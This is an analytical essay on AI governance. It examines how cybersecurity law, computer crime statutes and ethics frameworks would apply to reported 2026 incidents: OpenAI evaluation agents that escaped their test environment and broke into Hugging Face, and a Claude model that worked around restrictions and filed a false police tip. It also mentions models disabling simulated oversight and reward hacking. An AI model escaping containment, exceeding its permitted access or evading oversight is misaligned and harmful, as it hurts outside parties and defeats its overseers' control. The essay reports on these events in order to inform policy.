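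If the same thing happened now, the software's manufacturer would have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification. The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's page on the reporting rules, *Cyber Resilience Act*. The national security team that receives the notification shares it with its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. This could help other users of the software protect themselves, whoever found the flaw.

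It is less clear that an AI agent's use of a flaw would trigger the duty to report. According to the compliance website cyberresilienceact.eu, a flaw counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that "a malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. An agent trying to pass a test may have no malicious purpose, and the company that ran it had none. A cautious manufacturer would report the flaw anyway, since a criminal could use it too. Regulators could remove the doubt with guidance stating that unauthorised exploitation by an AI agent counts.

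OpenAI is a software manufacturer, but the Cyber Resilience Act applies to products made available on the EU market, and the research prototype that carried out most of the intrusion was never on that market. A similar condition may keep the prototype outside the reporting duty in the EU AI Act, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. Even for a released product, the Cyber Resilience Act mainly concerns whether an attacker could compromise the product. A chatbot could be well protected against intruders and still attack someone else's server.

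### Computer crime without an intending person

Computer crime law deals with the attacker. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly did what the agents did would be committing a crime. But prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent, and OpenAI's staff had intended the agents to attack practice targets inside a test.

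No court has decided how to assess intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion. Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggest that a clause on recklessness might apply. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI recklessly ignored a known risk by running a model that was good at hacking, with weakened safeguards and an indirect connection to the internet.

This argument has a serious difficulty because the clause requires intentional access. It applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. OpenAI maintains that nobody intended any access to Hugging Face.

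Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris*, a 1991 appeal over one of the first programs to spread by itself across the internet. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the program in 1988, and it disabled far more computers than he expected. The court upheld his conviction because the prosecution had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. The case shows that a person can be guilty of what a program does after its release, but it is a weaker precedent for OpenAI's situation because Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers.

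The warnings that OpenAI received make its position harder to defend. If staff knew in May that agents were getting onto the internet without permission, a prosecutor could argue that by July the company knew what would follow. That would still be difficult to prove, because someone can know that agents sometimes get online without knowing that they will break into another company. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise cases in which people use AI for illegal access, but it does not change what the prosecution must prove.

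The same statute allows victims to sue, but Hugging Face has chosen not to. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and complete records of the agents' activity, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. Delangue has also called for a law requiring companies to publish such records.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September 2026 under California's computer crime law. The complaint combines two statutes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The computer crime law applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to do so. A newer law, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system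 caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The newer law removes an excuse, but the nonprofit still has to persuade the court that OpenAI knowingly caused the access. Given what staff saw in May and June, it may have a better chance if the court accepts knowledge of the general danger as enough. If the court requires knowledge of this particular intrusion, the suit will probably fail on that point.

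Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports on a related case, in which a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary order against Perplexity, the developer of an AI agent that shops on Amazon for its users, on 4 August 2026. The court reasoned that a user who sends the agent to Amazon is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. OpenAI both built its agents and gave them their task, so this reasoning would seem to make OpenAI the party that accessed Hugging Face. But Perplexity's users wanted the agent to visit Amazon, so the decision offers little guidance on access that nobody wanted.

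British law has a similar difficulty. An offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to have intended to secure unauthorised access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies this as a possible gap and raises the question of whether negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be an offence.

Such an offence would fit OpenAI's conduct better, but it would need limits. Testing whether a model can hack is a safety measure, and companies might do less of it if one mistake could lead to prosecution. Limiting the offence to recklessness, and perhaps to developers that ignored clear warnings, would reduce this problem. The law would still apply only after an intrusion, and investigators would first have to find out which company's agents were responsible. Civil claims for negligence do not require proof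 of intent, but they raise other difficulties.

### The false police tip

Some harmful actions by AI agents involve no break-in. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described its models' unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

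The tip was marked as spam. The Philadelphia police nevertheless called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

Cybersecurity law barely applies to this event. A police tip page invites the public to send information, so using it is not obviously unauthorised access. The agent did not steal data or interrupt the service. A false tip arguably damages the integrity of police records, but so does every mistaken tip from a member of the public. Laws against false reports usually require a person who knows that the report is false, which raises the problem of intent again.

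The police had no technical sign of an attack to detect, and a more convincing tip might have led officers to investigate an innocent person. A duty to report only intrusions would not cover such a case, but a duty to report any serious unintended action by an agent outside its test environment could.

### Could ordinary security have prevented the attacks?

California argues in its complaint that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable", not a mysterious new kind of event, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. On this view, OpenAI mainly needed familiar safeguards: better isolation of its test systems, tighter limits on what each agent could reach, and logs that somebody checked and acted on.

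Much of the evidence supports this. Proper isolation would have prevented Anthropic's intrusions, which resulted from a configuration mistake. The problem may be common in the industry. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Instructing a model not to use the internet is a much weaker safeguard than giving it no connection.

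OpenAI's case supports the argument less fully. Its test environment was supposed to be isolated, and the agents got out through a flaw that was unknown at the time. Stricter limits inside the network could still have contained them. Monitoring also worked at least once: the tool raised an alert on 27 June, but people decided to continue. A law that required only isolation, access limits and logs would not have covered how staff should respond to that alert. It would also need to specify when a developer must stop a test, who has the authority to stop it, and whom the company must tell.

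Existing security duties also address a different risk. The GDPR requires security for personal data, and NIS2 mainly covers the systems an organisation uses to run its services. A test environment with no customer data may look unimportant to a company that considers only what an intruder could steal. The danger in July came from what the models inside could do to outsiders. A regulator could interpret "appropriate" security to include that danger, especially under Article 21 of NIS2, but companies would have little warning of what they had to do. An explicit duty to contain models during testing would be clearer and would not require new security methods.

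There is also a case for concentrating on the security of potential targets. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, the European Commission's vice-president for technology said in July 2026 that the first step in protecting Europe against AI-driven attacks was to apply its existing cybersecurity laws fully. She singled out NIS2 as urgent for member states, whose deadline for adopting it had passed almost two years earlier. Better security at the target works whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or a badly contained test. Hugging Face limited the damage because it detected the agents itself.

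However, this approach burdens the wrong organisations. Volunteer projects and small websites may be too small for NIS2 to cover and too poor to defend themselves against hundreds of agents. Even a well-run organisation can have unknown flaws. OpenAI could reduce the risk to all of them by securing one test environment.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to adapt its security guidance to AI. Its preliminary *Cyber AI Profile*, published in December 2025, covers securing AI systems, using AI to defend networks, and resisting attacks by criminals who use AI. A separate project adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to AI, with versions planned for single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. NIST has also drafted guidance on how developers of powerful models can manage the risk of misuse.

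An accidental attack by a developer's own agents fits awkwardly into this work. In the Hugging Face case, no criminal was using the model, and the main concern was not an outsider's attack on OpenAI's systems. The planned controls for agents are the most relevant part, because limits on what an agent can access protect outsiders as well as its owner. But NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, and NIST cannot inspect a developer's test environment or order the developer to stop a test.

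## Ethics principles: UNESCO, the OECD and the United Kingdom

Ethics principles can apply even when no personal data is involved and no system has been compromised, so they can in theory cover catastrophic risk. How much they help in practice depends on how specific they are and whether anyone has to follow them.

Two sets of principles have unusually wide support from governments. The first is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021 (UNESCO, 2021). All 193 member states backed it, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The United States, home to most developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), was not a member then. The second is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial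 Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles. The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, including the United States.

### UNESCO on safety and human decisions

UNESCO asks everyone involved with an AI system to prevent "unwanted harms" and fix weaknesses that attackers could exploit. It also wants governments and international bodies to write standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", but its Recommendation doesn't set those levels.

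Its provisions on human oversight mostly concern delegation. People should make the final decision when the effects may be irreversible or lives are at stake. They may hand over control in limited contexts, but the choice to do so remains theirs. Governments should make sure they can always trace responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, and should not give AI systems legal personality.

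These provisions would make OpenAI responsible for the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face and rule out blaming the agents. They are less useful for preventing such an intrusion. OpenAI had delegated attacks on practice targets to the agents, but nobody chose to give them control over another company's servers. UNESCO's text covers people who delegate too much, but has little about systems that do more than anyone delegated to them.

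UNESCO does not ask developers to make sure they can shut a system down. The word "termination" appears only in the definition of an AI system's life cycle, as the last stage. UNESCO lists "dual use" (technology with both peaceful and harmful uses) among the ethical issues and asks governments to work with researchers against malicious uses, but it does not mention weapons. Its closest reference to a long-term danger is a warning that AI could challenge "humans' special sense of experience and agency", which concerns how people see themselves.

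In its chapter on the environment, UNESCO calls for evidence that an AI application will work as intended or that its safeguards justify using it. Without that evidence, it says, the precautionary principle should prevail. If a government applied this rule to biological weapons, a developer would have to withhold a model if it could not rule out that the model would help a novice build one. The wording is general enough to permit that reading, but the paragraph opens with data and energy use, so UNESCO's members probably did not have weapons in mind.

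### The OECD on switching systems off

The OECD had already recommended in 2019 that AI systems remain safe under "foreseeable use or misuse". In May 2024 it revised the text to add intentional misuse to the risks that safeguards should address, and to include a clause on stopping systems that behave in undesired ways.

In a report to its ministers, the OECD (2024) proposed that clause as a response to the risk of people losing control of AI, which governments had discussed at a summit in the United Kingdom in November 2023. The adopted clause calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or safely decommission a system. It applies to systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour" and does not use the phrase "loss of control".

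The condition is broad, since undesired behaviour meets it even when nobody has been harmed. It would include deviations, the mildest degree on Apollo Research's scale. The clause was already relevant in late May 2026, when an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

But the clause recommends only that people be able to stop a system, and doesn't specify when they must. On 27 June OpenAI's staff considered an alert and let the evaluation continue. If they could have ended it, OpenAI had the mechanism that the OECD recommends and still failed to prevent the intrusion. The clause also doesn't call for developers to test whether a model might evade being stopped, although models have disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests. And a developer cannot decommission copies of a model once somebody has stolen its weights.

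A separate OECD principle calls for systematic risk management in every phase of a system's life. Its examples are harmful bias and risks to human rights (including safety, security and privacy), labour rights and intellectual property. The list is open, so a developer could add biological weapons or cyberattacks. However, neither the OECD nor UNESCO asks developers to find out whether their models have dangerous capabilities or indicates what level of capability would be too dangerous to release.

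### Where the two texts fall short

| Question | UNESCO | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Everyone involved with an AI system from research to termination, though most provisions address governments | Everyone with an active role in an AI system's life, including design and testing, and the governments that adhere |
| Trigger | None for most provisions; testing of systems that may threaten human rights should come before market release | None for risk management, which is continuous; undue harm or undesired behaviour for the clause on stopping systems |
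| Duty | Prevent harm, assess impacts and keep people in charge of irreversible decisions | Manage risks, guard against misuse and be able to override, repair or decommission a system |
| Power | None over companies; governments apply the text voluntarily | None; the text is not legally binding, though governments are expected to do their best |

Scope is the strongest point of both texts. Unlike many product rules, they apply during research and testing, so they cover even a model that never leaves the company. But their duties are vague, and no authority can enforce them.

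Such principles have influenced later law. According to the OECD's report, the EU AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty both adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system. By January 2024, the OECD's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Governments report these initiatives themselves, and the total does not show whether any of them made a dangerous model safer.

Governments' answers to an OECD questionnaire were more cautious. Some found it hard to turn the principles into practical measures, and several thought regulation was needed as well. One government called for more work on whether the principles are effective against the risks of frontier AI. When the OECD asked which risks of advanced AI were greatest, most respondents chose disinformation and threats to cybersecurity, but its chart of the answers covers only seven respondents.

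### What reviews of ethics guidelines counted

Like UNESCO and the OECD, many other organisations said little about catastrophic risk in their AI ethics guidelines. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, sorted the contents of 84 documents from governments, companies and other organisations into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

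Corrêa and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), with 200 documents and seventeen principles.

| Group of principles | Share of the 200 documents |
|---|---|
| Transparency, explainability and auditability | 82.5% |
| Reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness | 78% |
| Justice, equity, fairness and non-discrimination | 75.5% |
| Privacy | 68.5% |
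| Accountability and liability | 67% |

Almost all the documents were non-binding. None of the seventeen principles was specifically about weapons or loss of control, although one combined "human-centeredness" with alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

These figures do not show how many documents dealt with catastrophic risk, because a guideline about the danger of engineered pandemics and one about software reliability could both count under safety. Most of the documents also predate ChatGPT. Researchers later sorted 684 US federal texts by more specific risks.

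Hagendorff addressed the omission in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), a comparison of 22 guidelines. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in roughly 80% of them, but artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, was largely missing. Hagendorff thought this could be justified because the technology was speculative, and was more critical of the guidelines for leaving out political abuse and AI's hidden social and environmental harms. But he added that guidelines could reasonably discuss whether to prohibit some lines of research, since many AI researchers took the danger seriously.

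### Does catastrophic risk distract from present harms?

The argument sharpened in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, argued in a published reply that the letter focused on imagined future minds while companies were already exploiting workers, taking data without consent and flooding the public with synthetic media. In their view, such talk also makes the technology look more powerful than it is and draws attention away from the people who build and sell it. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and working conditions.

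Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that governments cannot wait for the worst harms to appear, because some may be irreversible. They estimated that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. They also argued that more capable AI could worsen present harms such as social injustice. For them, principles that cover bias and privacy but omit dangerous capabilities are incomplete.

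In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi used survey experiments with 10,800 participants to test whether concern about existential threats from AI crowds out concern about its immediate harms. Reading about existential threats made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about governments, because ministers have limited time and regulators limited staff.

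The events of 2026 make it harder to dismiss as speculation the risk that agents will escape their operators' control, but they do not establish how likely a catastrophe is. The Hugging Face case also supports part of the critics' argument, because the harm was real and immediate and followed from decisions by a company that had been warned. Duties to keep tests contained, report incidents and admit outside investigators would suit both sides.

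A law that covers only the most capable models misses a simple hiring tool that discriminates against women, and an audit for discrimination will not reveal whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. A regulator that can afford only one team of specialists still has to decide which risk to look for first.

### Turning principles into procedures

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, turns broad principles into tasks for an organisation. Its four functions are "govern" (assigning responsibilities), "map" (identifying how people will use a system and whom it may affect), "measure" (testing the system) and "manage" (dealing with the risks found).

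The framework is more specific about severe risks than UNESCO or the OECD. If a system poses catastrophic risks, it advises that "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them. It also asks organisations to decide in advance who is responsible for deactivating a system that departs from its intended use. OpenAI's staff faced this kind of decision on 27 June. A July 2024 supplement on generative AI lists twelve risks, including information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

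A developer that followed this advice strictly would address much of what the ethics principles omit. But the framework is voluntary, and each organisation sets its own tolerance for risk. A company could therefore test how well its model answers questions about pathogens, judge the result acceptable and release the model while still following the framework.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and impacts, audit itself and correct failures. The company can then hire an independent auditor to certify that it meets the standard. The certificate covers the company's management system, but does not show that any particular model is safe. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, but an audit of management procedures could easily miss something like the configuration mistake behind its models'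 intrusions in 2026.

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, argue that existing frameworks are too abstract for an auditor to apply directly. Their company, Eticas, sells audits and so has an interest in this conclusion, but their worked example supports it. To test the risk that a model will reveal personal information, an auditor puts an email address into the model's context (the text it receives while working) and checks whether the model later discloses it. The share of trials with a disclosure is converted into a severity score from 0 to 5, and the worst score determines the grade.

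They used published results for an early version of GPT-4. It disclosed the address in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of a disclosure, in 51% after one example and in 84% after three, so an auditor who tested only prompts without examples would have found no problem. The model received an E, the lowest grade.

Testing for dangerous capabilities requires the same steps. Somebody has to choose a task that represents real help with a weapon, decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities, and set a score at which the developer must stop. A safety principle doesn't specify any of these. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also note that the major regulations predate the widespread use of AI agents, for which many of the tests are still new.

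### The Council of Europe's treaty

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law requires governments that join to adopt measures on transparency, oversight, accountability and risk. They must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or ban.

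The convention binds states, so a company has a duty only where national law creates one. It applies most firmly to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a government may apply the convention's obligations or address the risks through other appropriate measures. The treaty does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.

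Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's research prototype would normally be exempt. A government could argue that testing hacking agents with an indirect route to the internet threatens other people's privacy, so the treaty applies. This argument is plausible because the exception depends on what the testing could do, so it could apply before an accident. Even then, no authority under the treaty can inspect a laboratory or stop a test.

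### The United Kingdom's five principles

The United Kingdom tried to put principles into practice through its existing regulators. In March 2023 the government proposed five principles, listed in SCL's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper* (2024). AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable, and should treat people fairly. Organisations should be suitably open about how their systems work, and someone should be accountable for them. People should be able to challenge a harmful outcome and obtain a remedy.

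Each regulator was to apply these principles within its own field, without a new AI law. The reasoning was that risk depends mainly on where and how people use a system. A tool that diagnoses disease needs different checks from one that approves loans, and the medicines and financial regulators already understand those fields. They also have enforcement powers; for example, the medicines regulator can have an unsafe device removed from the market, and serious violations can lead to prosecution.

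In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (February 2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explained where this approach fails. A highly capable general-purpose model can be used in many products at once, so one flaw can cause harm across the economy. No single regulator's remit covers all those uses. Existing rules usually apply to the organisations that use a model, but those organisations may be unable to identify or reduce its risks. The developer is often better placed to do so, but many regulators struggle to enforce their rules against developers. The department concluded that these developers "currently face the least clear legal responsibilities".

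Its own example was a biased model used in both healthcare and recruitment. At least one regulator already deals with the type of harm a biased hiring tool causes. The problem is worse for a model that can help make a pathogen. The data protection regulator could ask about the personal data in its training set, and the competition regulator could ask whether the company treated consumers fairly, but neither question is about the pathogen.

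The government also considered what it called autonomy risks, including the possibility that future agents would actively reduce human control, and said the likelihood of these risks was debated. Its main response was testing by the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which it had set up the year before. It also gave regulators £10 million to improve their AI expertise. It argued that binding duties for the few developers of the most capable models would eventually be necessary, but it feared that premature rules could target the wrong risks and promised to legislate only once it was confident.

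### The British position in late 2026

In *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, the law firm Cooley expected an update on those duties by the end of 2024. A new government took office that July and said it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models. By October 2026 ministers were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

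The tone changed on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham quoted a warning from the AI Security Institute to a parliamentary committee. The institute's directors had written to him the day before (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

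Burnham proposed four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes, such as medicine, and be kept from bad actors.

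These address catastrophic risk much more directly than the five principles of 2023, which did not mention human control. Independent checks could be especially useful. In a transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published (*Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026), the prime minister suggested placing outside experts inside AI companies. Such experts could see warnings like those of May and June 2026 without waiting for the company to report them.

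The guardrails have no legal force so far. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations. Byrne questioned whether they would cooperate, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the industry were worried too and had told him governments needed to intervene. Even a company that wants to cooperate may withhold information for commercial reasons, and an evaluator with no legal right of access would have to accept that.

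The binding measure closest to completion is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten security rules for essential services, extend them to data centres and managed IT providers, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. But like the EU's NIS2 Directive, the bill mainly places duties on organisations that might be attacked. As the government describes it, the bill would not require AI developers to contain their agents or to disclose that those agents have entered somebody else's systems.

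Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement on frontier AI before it introduces a dedicated law. It plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact". There is a reasonable case for seeking agreement first, since most leading developers are based abroad and a British law could do little about tests inside a laboratory in California. Common standards would also give companies less reason to move risky work to the country with the weakest rules.

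The plan's weakness is that a G20 agreement would not normally bind companies. Britain would still need its own law to compel a developer to report an incident or admit an inspector. It could pass one now for companies that offer models in the country, and adjust the details once other governments agree. Members of Parliament have been pressing for stronger domestic oversight, and the government identified the gap in February 2024.

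## Counting what AI policy documents cover: 684 US federal texts

In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) counted how many of 684 US federal AI policy documents covered each of 24 risks. These categories are narrower than those in reviews of ethics guidelines, which sorted documents under headings as broad as safety. The counts roughly show what federal lawmakers and agencies have paid attention to.

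### How the count works

The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and policies at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its coverage of US federal law was especially thorough from the start, according to *Introducing AGORA*. Hung and colleagues selected federal documents whose last major activity, such as proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The selection includes proposed bills as well as statutes, executive orders and agency documents.

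The 24 risks come from a taxonomy by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, whose researchers collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They sorted these into seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, and then into the 24 narrower types.

None of the types is called loss of control. The closest is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, which includes "reward hacking", where a system scores well on a task in a way its designers did not want. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would fit this type. A system's ability to copy itself to other computers falls under dangerous capabilities. That type covers abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the system's own behaviour. Deliberate use of AI for weapons or cyberattacks is a separate type.

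Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, scored each document for each risk. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk, and 2 means it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures. A score of 3 requires measures with clear procedures, usually at least a paragraph.

### What the documents raise

| Risk | Documents that raise it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures | Detailed share of those that raise it |
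|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39% | 107 | 40% |
| Unreliable or incapable AI | 261 | 38% | 71 | 27% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 | 26% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | 33% |
| Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% |
| AI goals in conflict with human goals | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |
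| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 1 | 11% |

Almost nine times as many documents cover the security of AI systems as cover goal conflict. The security category is about flaws in an AI system that someone could exploit, and would not normally include an AI system that attacks somebody else's computers. The imbalance therefore resembles the one in cybersecurity law, which mostly places duties on the organisation under attack.

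About 26% of the documents that mention goal conflict set out specific measures for it, and the share for privacy is about the same. Only 10 documents contain specific measures on goal conflict because few documents mention it at all. If as many mentioned it as mention privacy, about 48 would contain specific measures at the same rate. The rate for goal conflict is uncertain, however, because it is based on only 38 documents. If the model overrated the level of detail in three of the ten, the rate would fall to 18%.

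The misuse figures suggest that the federal government did not ignore catastrophic risk. As many documents have detailed measures on weapons and mass harm as on privacy, and the rate of detail for weapons is among the highest for any risk. Dangerous capabilities appear in 123 documents. Some of these probably also raise weapons and mass harm, so between 18% and 34% of all the documents raise at least one of the two risks, depending on the overlap.

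The paper's appendix mistakenly swaps the definitions of weapons and mass harm and of fraud and scams, which makes the weapons figure less certain. The fraud row has 160 documents, 62 of them detailed. If the error also affected the scoring, weapons would appear in 23% of the documents instead of 16%. That would strengthen the evidence that the documents address misuse, but it would not change the figures for goal conflict.

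Only nine documents cover multi-agent risks, and only one of them goes into detail. Hung and colleagues suggest that coverage is thin where harms are technically complex or build up gradually, or where it is unclear who is responsible, and multi-agent failures fit this description well. Only 21 documents cover the concentration of power among those who own powerful AI, and one of them does so in detail.

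### Comparison with what experts fear

The same research group had asked 272 experts how severe each of the 24 risks was. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes three rounds of questions between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw the panel's anonymous answers and could revise their own. For each risk in their field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030.

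The table sets some of their answers beside the document counts. The probabilities assume that nobody adds further measures against AI risks.

| Risk | Average expert estimate of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Documents that raise it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 123 | 40 |
| Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 21.0% | 112 | 48 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 21 | 1 |
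| AI goals in conflict with human goals | about 17% | 38 | 10 |
| Competitive pressure to release unsafe AI | 16.6% | 251 | 41 |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 91 | 25 |

Goal conflict and competitive pressure have almost the same estimate, but more than six times as many documents cover competitive pressure. False information has a lower estimate than goal conflict but appears in more than twice as many documents. Concentration of power has the widest mismatch in the table between its estimate and the number of documents that cover it.

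The probabilities are probably too high. Experts on a danger tend to give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The definition of catastrophe also includes purely financial losses. Even when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take cost-effective precautions, they gave each of the 24 risks a probability of at least 5%, which suggests that they rarely used the bottom of the scale.

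The ranking is more useful than the exact figures, but only where the differences are large. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and the 95% confidence interval for weapons runs from about 15% to 28%. The experts disagreed especially about goal conflict and dangerous capabilities, for which there is no historical record.

The experts expected precautions to help, lowering their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 9% for goal conflict. Each expert had to imagine what the precautions would be, so these figures do not support any particular law. But they do count against the view that goal conflict is too speculative for policy to affect. The experts gave the most responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

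### The scores for finance and health care

Hung and colleagues compared the documents with experts' ratings of vulnerability rather than severity. In a different part of the survey, experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk, from 1 to 5. Hung and colleagues converted each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector.

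For example, experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, which converts to 1. Only 20% of the documents counted under fraud mention finance, so the gap is 1 minus 0.2, or 0.8. For each sector, the researchers then squared its 24 gaps, averaged them and took the square root, which gives extra weight to the largest gaps. Finance had the largest overall gap of any sector. The labelling error may matter here, because if the documents counted under fraud are really about weapons, few of them would be likely to mention finance.

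A second score accounts for detail by taking the geometric mean of the simple share and a measure of how many of the documents are detailed. A sector that appears in 64% of the documents on a risk, but never in detail, gets a coverage value of about 0.25. Finance and health care have the largest gaps on this score. National security and information, which looked well covered by the simple share, do noticeably worse on it.

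These scores depend on an odd standard, under which the gap closes completely only if every document about a risk mentions every highly vulnerable sector. Hung and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic and say the scores should be used only to rank sectors. The ranking is still of little use for catastrophic risk, because a law that stopped developers from releasing a model able to help create a pathogen would protect hospitals and banks without naming either.

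### What a document count can't show

AGORA leaves out most laws that apply to AI but are not specifically about it. Finance and health care have much regulation of this kind, so a small number of AI documents does not necessarily mean little protection. Counting AI documents cannot establish whether general law also deals with dangerous models.

A detailed passage is not necessarily a strong rule either. A score of 3 means that a document describes measures, but it does not show whether they bind a developer, what triggers them or what an authority can do if the developer ignores them. The documents go into the most detail about public administration and national security, which suggests that many of them cover the government's own use of AI. Such rules would put no duty on a company testing a model in its own laboratory.

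Proposals count the same as statutes, and minor provisions the same as major ones. One entry in the archive, which counts as much as a major executive order, is a section of a flood-monitoring act that sets up a research fellowship at the National Weather Service and mentions AI as a possible topic. That section took 664 days to get from proposal to enactment, whereas OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

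Entries like the fellowship also pull all the percentages down, because nobody would expect them to discuss AI systems escaping control, so the 6% for goal conflict is easy to misread. A single well-enforced statute on the subject could do more than 300 documents that mention it, but would add only one to the count. Knowing how many of the 10 detailed documents are in force and whom they bind would be more informative, but the published totals combine enacted and proposed documents.

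The count ends about six months before the intrusion into Hugging Face. It also excludes state laws, some of which deal directly with frontier models, and would not include any classified federal policies.

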